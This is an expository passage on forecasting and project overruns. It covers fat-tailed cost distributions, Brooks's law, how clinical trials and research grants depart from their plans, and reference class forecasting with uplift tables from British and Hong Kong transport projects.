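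An α below 2 implies an infinite average, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that IT projects have no finite average cost overrun. This takes the curve too literally, since no sponsor has infinite money. Bernhardsson's model has the same problem when σ varies between tasks. In his fitted version, one task in 10,000 takes at least 55 million times its estimate. A one-day task would then last about 150,000 years, but people would cancel it long before that.

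The IT data leave out cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect that including them would make the record worse, because organisations tend to cancel projects that are in serious trouble. Including them would probably raise the share of bad projects, but the most extreme overruns might look rarer, because cancelling a project stops its cost from rising. The companies may also not be typical, since only 29 of the 367 that the researchers approached agreed to supply data.

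Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that the tail arises because components of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one spreads to others. They simulated a system of 300 components in which one component goes over budget and passes the same overrun to everything that depends on it. The results followed a power law only above about 29 times the budget. The simulation also used large initial shocks, of up to 280 times a component's cost, and included one component on which 75 others depended. It shows that dependence can produce a fat tail, but it doesn't establish that dependence caused the tail seen in real IT projects.

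Other data fit a distribution with a thinner tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 106 software projects at a single company. The projects took twice as long as estimated on average, and the ratios of actual to estimated time were lognormal. In *Activity delay patterns in project networks* (2023), Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues examined 180 construction schedules containing about 300,000 activities, of which some 100,000 finished late. They assumed that the causes of delay multiply. For example, an activity twice as long has twice the delay, and complicated connections to other activities increase it further. The logarithm of the delay is then a sum of many small influences, which tends towards a bell curve.

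Vazquez and colleagues corrected delays for each activity's planned length, its links to other activities and the words in its name. Activities with "piping" or "excavation" in their names tended to have long delays, and those with "check" had short ones. The remaining variation in delay was close to lognormal, with a σ of 1.15, so among late activities that were alike in these respects, the average delay was nearly twice the median.

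The two results are compatible because a mixture of lognormals with different spreads can have a fatter tail than any one of them. Vazquez and colleagues had also removed much of the variation that remains in a study of whole projects.

### Brooks's law

Managers often respond to a delay by adding people. In one British study, about half of the managers whose projects ran more than 30% over did so. Brooks warned against this in *The Mythical Man-Month*: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

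Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project can delay it further, because somebody who already knows the project has to train each newcomer and because a larger team has more pairs of people who may need to coordinate. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 people form 10 pairs and 10 people form 45. Some work also cannot be divided, and Brooks compared it to bearing a child, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it.

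Brooks's worked example starts with three people who have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first month's work takes them two months, which leaves 9 person-months. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The other two do 2 person-months of work in that time, leaving 7 for a team of five. They would finish after 4.4 months, whereas the original three would have needed 5. Brooks concludes that the product is still as late as it would have been without the new people, because the team also has to divide the work again and test for longer. Those extra tasks would have to take about 3 person-months to cancel the gain, and more than that to make the project later.

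Whether the law holds therefore depends on how much time the disruption takes, and McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, thinks Brooks overestimated it. He doubts that three people could do enough in two months for newcomers to need a whole month to catch up. He also asks what "later" is measured against. Suppose a team believes it is three weeks from release when it has six months of work left. New people would have time to become useful, but the project would still miss its date, and everyone would blame the newcomers. McConnell accepts that adding people does harm, but only near the true end of the project. Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification, although twenty years later he still considered it the best rough approximation.

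Evidence on team size supports part of Brooks's reasoning. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) examined 201 open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Allowing for how closely people worked together, it found that doubling a team reduced each member's average output by 22% to 30%, so the larger team would still produce about 40% to 56% more in total. The study compares team sizes rather than the effects of adding people late, so it leaves out the time spent training them and dividing the work again. It also measures output by changes to code, which may not be progress, and other studies of similar data have found that members of larger teams produce more.

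The estimating company QSM found that, among large projects in its own database, big teams did not take notably longer than average but had more defects and higher costs. Adding people may therefore harm a project's budget and quality more than its schedule.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that a developer with capable AI agents produces more work, but colleagues then have more to fit together with their own, so each additional person creates more coordination work for the rest of the team. The paper predicts smaller and more autonomous teams, and suggests that five engineers with agents could match fifty without them. These claims are based on a theoretical model, with some support from the early success of small start-ups. Teams made up entirely of agents also have to communicate and avoid duplicating work, but according to *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*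 (2026), researchers still know little about how this overhead grows with the number of agents.

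## How research projects depart from their original aims

Research produces knowledge, and what a team learns in the first year can change what is worth doing in the second. Road builders, by contrast, may finish late and over budget, but they usually build the road they planned. Suppose a laboratory wins a four-year grant to develop a heart drug, then finds after a year that the compound does nothing for the heart but shrinks tumours in mice. It could keep to its plan and waste three years, or it could switch to cancer, in which case an evaluator who compared the results with the application would find that it had achieved none of its aims.

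When a research project changes its aims, the gap between plan and outcome may reflect good judgement as well as bad forecasting. The overrun formula is also no longer meaningful, because it compares the cost of one project with the estimate for a different one.

### Intended and realised strategy

*Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) distinguishes an organisation's intended strategy, which is what it sets out to do, from its realised strategy, which is the pattern in what it actually does. Intentions that the organisation carries out are its deliberate strategy, and those it drops are its unrealised strategy. An emergent strategy is a pattern that develops although nobody intended it. If a laboratory sets out to develop a heart drug but switches to a cancer drug, the heart drug is an unrealised strategy and the cancer drug is an emergent one.

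Mintzberg and Waters treat deliberate and emergent strategies as two ends of a continuum, because pure cases of either hardly exist. A perfectly deliberate strategy would need precise intentions that everyone shares and no interference from outside events. Most research lies between the two ends. A funder that names a disease and lets scientists choose how to study it has what Mintzberg and Waters call an umbrella strategy, in which leaders set boundaries and others decide what to do within them. At the emergent end are imposed strategies, which outside events force on an organisation.

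In *Need a strategy?*, Mintzberg (2016) advises managers to let strategies grow, and sometimes to pretend not to notice a new one until it succeeds or fails. That may be good advice, but an emergent strategy is not necessarily a good one. A team may change direction because it learned something, or because it failed at the original task and drifted to an easier one.

### What Popper's argument rules out

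Logic also prevents a research plan from being complete. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on his argument, divides it into five steps. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history, no scientific theory of historical development can support such predictions, and the historicist programme fails.

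Popper's argument depends mainly on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, which he thought nearly self-evident. Someone who could state today what physicists will discover in 2040, along with the evidence for it, would already have made the discovery. For the same reason, a research plan cannot include the findings that will later lead the team to revise it.

The argument rules out less prediction than its wording suggests. Nobody can know everything about a discovery beforehand, but people can often know something about it. When a trial compares a drug with a placebo, for example, researchers know the possible answers in advance and can estimate how likely each one is.

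Researchers can sometimes forecast when a project will finish even when they cannot forecast what it will find. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read human DNA within 15 years for $3 billion, and its leaders declared the work complete in 2003, two years early. Many biologists had expected the sequence to contain about 100,000 genes, but it had little more than 20,000. The team could forecast the date because it knew roughly how much DNA there was and already had a method for reading it. The date still depended on what counted as complete, since other researchers did not read the last 8% until 2022. Researchers could not make a comparable calculation for the leukaemia cure in Kahneman and Tversky's example, because nobody knew which method would work.

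Popper's argument also gives no idea of how often research departs from its plans, or by how much. That takes data.

### How often clinical trials recruit on time

Clinical trials provide the best data because researchers are supposed to publicly register how many participants they want and which outcomes they will measure before they begin. Anyone can later compare the plan with the result.

*Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) examined 388 trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health Research. Only 53% recruited as many people as originally planned, and a third extended their recruitment period. The table compares the most recent of these trials with three earlier reviews.

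| Period of the review | Trials | Reached the original target | Extended recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2002 | 122 | 31% | 54% |
| 2002–2008 | 73 | 55% | 45% |
| 2004–2016 | 151 | 40% | 32% |
| 2017–2020 | 174 | 61% | 37% |

Some of the apparent improvement may come from a change in the sample, because the latest group includes trials from journals that the previous review left out.

Of the 388 trials, 245 reached their final target, but 79 of those needed an extension. The other 166, or 43% of all the trials, reached it without extra time, though some may have lowered the target first. In a more direct count, *Opportunities and challenges of delivering digital clinical trials* reports that 20 of 50 British trials in mental health and neurology met their original target on time.

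Three in ten of the trials that Jacques and colleagues studied changed their recruitment target, and two thirds of those lowered it. A smaller trial can reliably detect only larger effects, so a team that halves its sample may no longer be able to answer its original question, even if it reaches the new target. But a shortfall does not always matter. One of the mental health and neurology trials stopped short of its target because fewer participants had dropped out than expected, so it already had enough data.

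Some of the delay comes from simple mistakes in planning. Marks, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment*, describe the most basic forecast:

recruitment time = participants needed ÷ (sites × recruits per site per month)

A trial that needs 480 people and has 16 hospitals, each recruiting one person a month, should finish recruiting in 30 months. But hospitals rarely all start at once. If they open at a steady rate over the first 15 months, they will have recruited 120 people by then instead of 240. The remaining 360 will take another 22.5 months, for a total of 37.5.

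A wrong guess about the recruitment rate is harder to correct. Marks and colleagues applied statistical models to six finished trials, including Booster, which tried to help middle-aged people stay physically active. Booster's planners expected to recruit 600 people in 25 months, and a model that allowed for chance variation gave a 95% interval of 23.1 to 27.0 months. The trial recruited 282 people in 25 months, and at that pace reaching 600 would have taken 53 months. The interval was so narrow because the model allowed only for chance variation around the planned rate, not for an error in the rate itself. Marks and colleagues recommend such models partly for their narrow intervals, but here the narrowness was misleading.

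Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, followed 347 trials that ethics committees in four countries had approved in 2016. Of these, 108 (31%) ended early or recruited less than 90% of the planned number of participants. The share was similar, at 28%, for trials approved between 2000 and 2003.

Poor recruitment ended 49 of the trials, which usually means that they could not answer their question. Another 25 stopped because researchers already had an answer: the treatment was clearly helping, clearly harming or very unlikely to work, or outside evidence had settled the matter. Researchers made results public for 23 of these 25 trials, compared with 30 of the 49 that recruited too few people.

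### Outcomes dropped and added

A trial can recruit enough participants and still report outcomes other than those its researchers planned to measure. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. It compared each paper with the primary outcomes (the main results a trial is designed to measure) and secondary outcomes (all others) that the researchers had specified before the trial began.

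| | Primary outcomes | Secondary outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Specified in advance | 97 | 818 |
| Reported as specified | 74 | 450 |
| Reported, but not as specified | 4 | 1 |
| Not reported | 19 | 367 |

The papers also included 365 new outcomes that were not identified as new. In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, 386 of the trials' 915 intended outcomes were unrealised, and at least 365 of the reported outcomes were emergent.

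Such changes can make a useless treatment look effective. The trials had about 12 secondary outcomes each. If a treatment does nothing, and each of 12 independent outcomes has a 5% chance of looking statistically significant, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

Researchers who choose what to report after seeing the data could then report a false positive nearly half the time. Real outcomes are correlated, so the true rate is usually lower, but each undeclared outcome added is another opportunity for a false positive.

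Changing an outcome can also be sensible, for example when a better test becomes available or the planned one proves unreliable. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted an outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, as the reporting guidelines allow. The papers declared only about one in seven of the new outcomes.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* replied that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", since the original choice of outcomes can be wrong. That is true, but it is a reason to declare the change. Two other journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, which is hard to accept because the papers added almost as many new outcomes as they left out.

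The problem extends beyond those five journals and six weeks. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 27% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and hepatology. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a systematic review of 27 studies in which the median rate was 31%. In that review, switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials where researchers could check its effect, so not every discrepancy should be treated as an attempt to deceive. In the gastroenterology and hepatology trials, the most common discrepancy was that researchers had measured the outcome at a different time.

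### How far research moves from the grant

Grants are harder to study because few have a public list of measurable aims. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) compares the topics of grants with those of the resulting publications. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) assigns each of its grants to categories such as a disease or a field of research. The researchers trained a model on these grants, then used it to classify the publications that resulted from more than 90,000 of them.

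Seventy percent of the publications had at least one category that the grant did not, or 58% after the researchers merged similar categories. Only 13%, or 11% after merging, shared no category with the grant. Most research therefore extended beyond its stated subject without abandoning it. In an old argument about science policy, people who think that discoveries come from unexpected places can cite these figures, and so can people who think that funding a disease produces research on that disease.

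The funder's targeted calls for proposals did not keep research narrow. Publications from grants that answered these calls were about four percentage points more likely to contain a new category than publications from other grants.

These figures are a loose measure of departures from plan. Scientists may have intended to work in a new category from the start without mentioning it in the grant's summary. Comparing topics would also not detect a team that stayed within its subject but failed at everything it proposed. Li and Yan (2019), in *Are NIH-funded publications fulfilling the proposed research?*, compared keywords and found that publications matched the grant less well as time passed. Aslan and colleagues found a similar but slow drift, with each additional year raising the chance of a new category by less than one percentage point.

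*A comparison of subgroup analyses in grant applications and publications* compares what researchers planned with what they published. Subgroup analyses test whether a treatment works differently in particular kinds of patient. The publications completely matched the proposal in only 20 of 79 funded projects. Researchers reported 46 of the 149 subgroups they had planned, along with 143 they had not planned. For most of the published analyses, they did not say whether the analysis had been planned.

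Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* reports on interviews with 21 biomedical scientists, almost all of whom stressed the role of lucky accidents. Several also described failures that led to something useful. Others changed direction because of circumstances, such as malaria researchers whose institutions moved them to work on COVID-19. That change was imposed on them, so it isn't evidence of how well their malaria research had been going. One scientist compared some funders to trains, which can reach only a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Twenty-one interviews cannot show how common each reason is, but they do show that researchers change subject for different reasons.

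### Three programmes compared

Large programmes leave more evidence of why their results differed from their plans. All three in the table missed an important target, for different reasons.

| Programme | Original aim | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Webb Space Telescope | See the first galaxies in infrared light | Launch in June 2014 for $5.0 billion (2009 baseline) | Launched in December 2021 for $9.7 billion |
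| Human Brain Project | Simulate the human brain on a supercomputer | Ten years from 2013, for about €1 billion | Ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without the simulation |
| Fifth Generation project | Build computers that reason from stored knowledge and handle human language | Ten years from 1982, with budgets agreed year by year | Built working prototypes by 1992 for about $400 million, but few people used them |

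The Webb telescope was a severe failure of planning, though not of research. It cost about 95% more than the baseline set in 2009, when NASA formally committed to a budget and launch date. Early estimates were far lower than that baseline. In 1997 NASA hoped to build the telescope for $0.5 billion, excluding launch and operations, and to launch it in 2007. The 450% overrun that critics often quote implies a baseline of about $1.8 billion, close to the estimates from around 2000.

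Most of the causes of the James Webb Space Telescope's delays and cost overruns had little to do with changing scientific aims. The early estimates came before engineers had designed the folding mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court. An independent panel in 2010 blamed the overrun on budgeting and management, and found that the 2009 budget had not allowed enough for foreseeable problems. A 2018 review listed human error and excessive optimism among the causes of further delay. Workers had damaged valves with the wrong solvent, and fasteners had come loose from the sunshield's cover during a test.

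NASA reduced the James Webb Space Telescope's mirror from a planned 8 metres to 6.5, but the telescope still achieved its main purpose. Astronomers have used it to observe galaxies as they were less than 300 million years after the Big Bang. They have also used it to analyse the atmospheres of planets around other stars, which was hardly a practical aim when planning began. Astronomers announced the first planet orbiting a Sun-like star in 1995 and first detected the atmosphere of such a planet in the early 2000s. This is emergent strategy working well, because the new use added to the original one. It does not excuse the cost overrun, because NASA took part of the extra money from its other science programmes.

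The Human Brain Project changed its aims because it could not achieve them. Its first leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union chose the project as one of two scientific flagships in January 2013. By the summer of 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists had signed an open letter criticising its narrow approach and its management, and threatening a boycott. In 2015, a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. The project replaced its leadership structure and put more emphasis on tools that other neuroscientists could use.

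The Human Brain Project ended with a detailed atlas of the brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, and thousands of papers. Researchers had simulated parts and simplified versions of the brain, but nothing close to the original goal of simulating a whole human brain. Nobody had enough data on how human brain cells connect, and neuroscientists disagreed about how much detail a simulation would need. Faster computers could not have solved either problem. Giving up the goal was probably the right decision, and the tools may prove valuable, but they differ from what the project proposed when it won its funding competition.

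Japan's Fifth Generation project came much closer to its engineering targets. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted to move beyond conventional computers to machines that drew logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. The planners aimed for hardware that could make 100 million to one billion logical inferences per second. By 1992, roughly on time, the prototypes had passed the lower figure.

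By then few people wanted such machines. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that special hardware for logical inference had little advantage, and most programmers used other programming languages. The ministry offered the software free to anyone. Logical rules also handled the ambiguity of ordinary language poorly. Computers that translate and converse well came decades later, using neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text.

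The project shows how little we may learn about a field from whether a team finishes on time. The engineers could forecast the speed of their own machine quite well, but not that cheaper machines would make it unnecessary or that a rival approach would eventually reach the larger goal. They could not have foreseen either from a record of late computer projects, because lateness was not their main problem.

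### Telling adaptation from relabelled failure

A laboratory that switched from studying heart disease to studying cancer might publish the same final paper as one that failed with its heart drug, searched its data for anything promising, and then described cancer as its aim from the start. Readers could not tell the two apart from the paper alone, but they could with a written record of the original aim and the date and reason for each change.

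The date of a change can show whether researchers altered their aim before or after they could see which choice would make them look successful. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* used the edit history of an American trial register to examine 51 trials with substantial changes to their outcomes. The trial teams recorded one change during enrolment, 31 after they had finished collecting data for the main outcome, and 19 after publication. A late entry does not prove a late decision, because the team may have been slow to update the register, but it leaves the team without its best evidence that it did not choose the outcome to suit the data.

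Researchers seldom explain why they made a change, though a reason would let others judge whether it made sense. In 90% of the sleep trials with changes, neither the register nor the paper disclosed them. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* examined 466 publications and found that 27% reported primary outcomes that did not match the registered ones at all. Only four publications gave specific reasons for a mismatch, such as delays during the COVID-19 pandemic.

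A project's original aim should stay on the record even when its replacement is a good one. The Human Brain Project's history is unusually clear because the open letter and the mediation report show when and why its direction changed. Critics forced the change less than two years into the project, so its leaders did not invent the new aim at the end to cover a failure. An evaluator should still record that the simulation failed, and ask separately whether the atlas and the software were worth €600 million. The European Union chose the project over other finalists partly because of the simulation, and nobody knows whether a proposal for an atlas and shared software would have won.

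Records of a project's original aims also help correct convenient memories of them. When the Fifth Generation project was ending in 1992, its research director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that outsiders had exaggerated its aims. He was partly right, since foreign commentators had described it as a plan to dominate the world's computer industry. But the planners had set ambitious goals themselves. Those they presented in Tokyo in 1981 included a translation system with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy.

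A record of a project's aim is of little use if the aim is too vague for any result to count as failure. "Simulate a human brain by 2023" is specific enough to fail, unlike "advance our understanding of the brain". If funders punish every departure from the plan, researchers will favour vague aims, and some will persist with work that they know is pointless. The rule that Goldacre and colleagues applied avoids much of this problem because it lets researchers change their plans as long as they say so. Funders that release money in stages could ask for a few sentences on any changes before each payment. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after writing the protocol, and their paper names both and explains why they were added.

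## Correcting an estimate with the record of similar projects

If most earlier railways cost far more than estimated, a planner can add the usual overrun to the estimate for a new one without knowing what will go wrong this time. Flyvbjerg developed this method, called reference class forecasting, from Kahneman and Tversky's advice, and several governments now use it. Past railways are a more useful guide for the next planner than research projects that changed their aims, because planners usually get roughly the railway they proposed.

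### From a record to a budget

The planner first chooses a reference class of finished projects. Flyvbjerg advises one that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for its projects to be comparable with the new one. The planner then calculates each finished project's overrun and sorts the results by size. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this for the British government with 172 roads. They found that 40% of the roads had gone no more than 10% over their estimates, and 80% no more than 32% over.

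Next, whoever is paying decides how much risk of an overrun to accept. That decision fixes the uplift, which is the percentage to add to the estimate:

budget = estimate × (1 + uplift)

The last step is to add an uplift to the cost estimate. A sponsor who accepts a 20% risk of going over budget on a new road adds 32%, because only a fifth of the earlier roads exceeded their estimates by more than that.

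| Type of project | Past projects | Uplift for a 50% risk | Uplift for a 20% risk | Uplift for a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | no figure |

In Flyvbjerg's worked example, planners estimate that a railway will cost £4 billion. They add 40%, or £1.6 billion, if the sponsor accepts a 50% risk of overrun, and 68%, or £2.7 billion, if the sponsor accepts only a 10% risk. Reducing the risk from 50% to 10% therefore adds another £1.1 billion. Neither percentage depends on the railway's route or design. Planners may add a smaller percentage only if they have evidence that they estimate better than the planners of earlier railways did.

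The first recorded use of this method was in October 2004, when the consultants Ove Arup reviewed a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh for the Scottish Parliament. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The new uplifts gave £357 million for a 50% risk of overrun and £400 million for a 20% risk. Arup thought even these were probably too low, because the reference class measured overruns from final approval and the tram had not reached that stage. Edinburgh eventually built a single line from parts of two planned ones, so there is no final cost to compare with the forecast.

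Flyvbjerg recommends the median (50%) uplift for a government that funds many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. But adding up medians is a mistake when overruns are skewed, as it was with software tasks. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives rail a median overrun of 19% and an average of 30%, even after leaving out the most extreme projects. A ministry that built 100 railways, each estimated at £100 million, would set aside £11.9 billion using the median but could expect to spend £13 billion. The update recommends using the average for economic appraisals.

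Since August 2004, Britain has required local authorities to make such adjustments when they seek national money for transport projects. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* says the adjustment for optimism must take an outside view, and gives reference class forecasting as an example.

### Hong Kong's roads

In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) tested whether a government could build a reference class from its own files. They collected data on 25 completed road projects that each cost more than HK$100 million. Officials had estimated each project's cost when the government broadly accepted the project, when the government set aside money for design, and when the project was ready to build. The uplifts needed to correct these estimates shrank as the plans became more detailed.

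| Stage of the estimate | Cost, 50% risk | Cost, 20% risk | Time, 50% risk | Time, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly accepted | 13% | 44% | 26% | 75% |
| Money set aside for design | 7% | 34% | 22% | 53% |
| Ready to build | −1% | 14% | 8% | 26% |

To check the earliest cost uplifts, the researchers removed one project at a time, calculated the uplifts from the others, and looked at whether they would have covered the missing project's overrun. The uplift meant to leave a 50% chance of overrun was enough for 9 of 18 projects, and the one meant to leave a 20% chance was enough for 14. These results are close to the intended rates, but the test was almost certain to produce them, because about half of any group of projects lies above its median and removing one project barely changes the median. Testing whether the uplifts work for new projects would require data from projects planned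 later.

The test also shows that a correct uplift can be far off for an individual project. The 18 projects' final costs ranged from 52% below their estimates to 68% above. With the 20% uplift, the project furthest below its estimate would have had a budget two and a half times its final cost.

These uplifts replace the officials' own allowances for risk, which the researchers had removed. When the researchers added the allowances back, they found signs that the two earlier estimates were too high. Hong Kong's engineers had apparently allowed too much for risk. If so, the outside view would have been a reason to cut budgets.

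### Comparisons with other methods

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which extrapolates the final cost and date from how the work done so far compares with the plan. They used 56 real construction projects and four reference classes, ranging from a whole sector to a single company. Reference class forecasting had the smallest average percentage errors for both cost and time, and the class drawn from the same company gave the best cost forecasts. Batselier and Vanhoucke also rated it the most stable method, which is to be expected because the forecast is made once, before work starts, and never revised.

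Bayram and Al-Jibouri (2016), in *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects' Costs*, ran a stricter test with 420 public buildings in Turkey. They built their forecasting models from 316 and tested them on the other 104. Reference class forecasting and regression were generally the most accurate. According to the Department for Transport's review, reference class forecasting worked best for rough estimates made before design, and regression worked better once the design was finished.

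An Australian comparison gave a less favourable result. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) studied a road authority that based its risk allowances on past performance, for example requiring 10% to 20% on a detailed estimate. It compared the authority's projects with others that used a conventional fixed allowance, and with water projects whose estimators assessed the risk of each component separately. The last column combines the average error with the spread around it.

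| How estimators allowed for risk | Projects | Average difference between actual cost and estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges based on past projects | 36 | −9.7% | 14.5 | 17% |
| Conventional fixed percentage | 38 | +3.9% | 10.1 | 11% |
| Separate risks for each component | 11 | −3.5% | 6.0 | 7% |

The road authority's estimates were further from the actual costs than the conventional method's, and they replaced a small optimistic bias with a larger pessimistic one. Liu and colleagues still count this as an improvement because the authority's projects tended to finish under budget. The comparison is rough, since the three groups built different things and only a fifth of project managers answered the survey behind the conventional figures. The authority's ranges were also a loose version of reference class forecasting.

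Some of the other evidence is weaker than it sounds. The consultancy that holds Flyvbjerg's database wrote the Department's review, which cites studies of offshore wind farms as evidence that the method makes a project more likely to finish on time and on budget. The studies recommended larger budgets and longer schedules, which would have that effect regardless of how they were chosen. The review also says that combining inside and outside views made forecasts for a bridge more accurate, but the bridge was hypothetical. It does report one case in which another method did better, a Saudi model that predicted overruns from the causes of earlier ones.

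The method also helps with personal plans, though less reliably. In four studies with 1,425 people, Friesdorf asked participants to recall when they had finished similar projects relative to the deadline or, in some versions, to their original prediction. Their forecasts for a current project were less optimistic in three of the four studies. In Buehler's tutorial experiment, recalling the past helped only when students had to connect it with the new task.

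### When several classes fit

A project belongs to many classes at once. A British railway can be grouped with other railways, other British projects or other large construction contracts, and each class has its own record of overruns. The table applies the published records of three rail classes to Flyvbjerg's £4 billion example.

| Reference class | Projects | Addition for a 50% risk | Addition for a 20% risk |
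|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 guidance | 46 | £1.6 billion | £2.3 billion |
| 2020 update, worldwide | 355 | £0.8 billion | £2.4 billion |
| 2020 update, Britain only | 18 | £0.5 billion | £2.7 billion |

The addition for a 50% risk varies by a factor of more than three between classes of projects. The additions for a 20% risk are much closer, but still differ by about £400 million. A promoter could choose whichever class gives the most convenient answer and sincerely defend that choice.

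The 2020 update treats a class of fewer than 20 projects as too small, which rules out the British rail class. It also tests whether project types and regions differ enough to need separate classes, but such a test can easily miss a real difference when the sample is small. The median overrun for bridges and tunnels was 51% in Britain and 20% worldwide. Because there were only six British cases, the difference was not statistically significant, and the update recommends the worldwide figure. That figure may be the best available, but the test does not show that British bridges and tunnels have similar overruns to those elsewhere.

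Batselier and Vanhoucke got their best results from the narrowest reference class, but reliable statistics need many cases. In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) tried to make the choice of class less arbitrary. They interviewed project managers, identified six properties that make projects similar, and tested classes based on those properties on 52 real projects. A planner who matched a new project on all six properties would often have few projects left to compare it with.

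A detailed table of uplifts may contain less information than it appears to. In the 2020 update, the cost uplift for a 20% risk is 60% at final approval and 121% at the earliest stage for rail, and 47% and 108% for roads. The difference is 61 percentage points for rail, roads, bridges, tunnels and buildings alike. This suggests that the consultants applied one general adjustment to every project type instead of measuring early overruns separately for each.

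### When the record is out of date

Forecasters who use a reference class assume that today's estimators make the same errors as earlier ones. In Hong Kong, estimates became more accurate after the government introduced a formal risk analysis in 1993. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore left earlier projects out of the class, which made it smaller but more relevant.

Reference class forecasting can make the record it relies on obsolete. In 2012 a British transport official told the researchers that project costs were under control and that the uplifts had become too high. Chapman's record of English roads is consistent with this. The 2004 road uplift of 32% should have been too small for a fifth of the schemes after 2008, but it would have covered all of them, since the largest overrun was 31%. The comparison is rough because some of the schemes' estimates may already have included an allowance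 for risk.

Unnecessarily large uplifts tie up money that could have paid for other projects. They may also encourage waste, because builders tend to spend whatever reserves they have. There was no strong evidence of this in Hong Kong, since half of the projects there cost less than their early budgets. To guard against such waste, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest letting the contract manager spend the first 10% and the project manager another 10%, while keeping a further 20% under central control. Without such limits, spending one project's reserve could raise the uplift for the next, because overruns are usually measured against an estimate without reserves, and any reserve spent is therefore recorded as an overrun.

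Promoters can also cancel out the uplift by lowering their estimates. Suppose a city believes it can win funding for a tram only if the official cost is no more than £200 million. If it knows that the ministry will add 40%, it can submit an estimate of £143 million. The Department for Transport publishes its uplifts in a *TAG* workbook. Flyvbjerg accepts that better methods will achieve little where planners benefit from low estimates, and wants independent reviewers to make the forecasts.

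Choosing the project with the lowest estimate causes a different problem, even when the estimators are honest. In the earlier example of ten projects with a true cost of 100 each, the winning estimate averaged 69. Adding 44% to every estimate would give the winner about the right budget, but the other nine would average 149, and the same project would still win. Uplifts can improve a choice between a road and a railway, however, because the two have different uplifts.

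### Whether a project is really unique

Planners may object that no reference class fits because nobody has built anything like their project. In his 2021 list of biases in project management, Flyvbjerg calls this uniqueness bias, the tendency to see one's project as more singular than it is.

Flyvbjerg argues that people naturally focus on a project's unusual features, though most projects are new only to the people planning them. A city's first metro is new to that city, but it will use the same kinds of tunnels, trains and signals as dozens of other metros. He expects the outside view to help most in such cases, because planners are likely to be most optimistic where they have no experience of their own.

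The claim is plausible, but Flyvbjerg's evidence for it is indirect. He reviewed several hundred transport forecasts and found none that used a reference class. The planners neglected the record, but they may have done so because nobody had compiled the data or because they preferred a low figure.

A unique design is also a poor reason to reject an uplift. The uplift is based on the errors in past estimates for similar projects, so rejecting it makes sense only if there is reason to think this estimate is more accurate than those were. Unfamiliar geology or an untested signalling system would normally make the estimate less accurate, which calls for a larger uplift.

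Some projects lack useful precedents. Liu and colleagues point out that a country may never build enough nuclear power plants or large desalination plants for a statistical analysis. Including foreign plants would enlarge the class but mix different regulators and suppliers. Flyvbjerg accepts that a class is harder to find for new technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than any in the record, which is a serious weakness if the distribution has a fat tail.

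The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* cites the new coronavirus in March 2020 as a case where it was unclear whether to compare it with all pandemics or only with certain types. Vaccine developers had a more obvious comparison in earlier vaccines, but it would have misled them about how fast they could work. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years, while regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year. The COVID-19 projects had advantages that the earlier ones lacked: governments paid for factories before the trials finished, companies overlapped stages that they normally ran in sequence, and scientists had already worked on related viruses.

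### Techniques that change the plan

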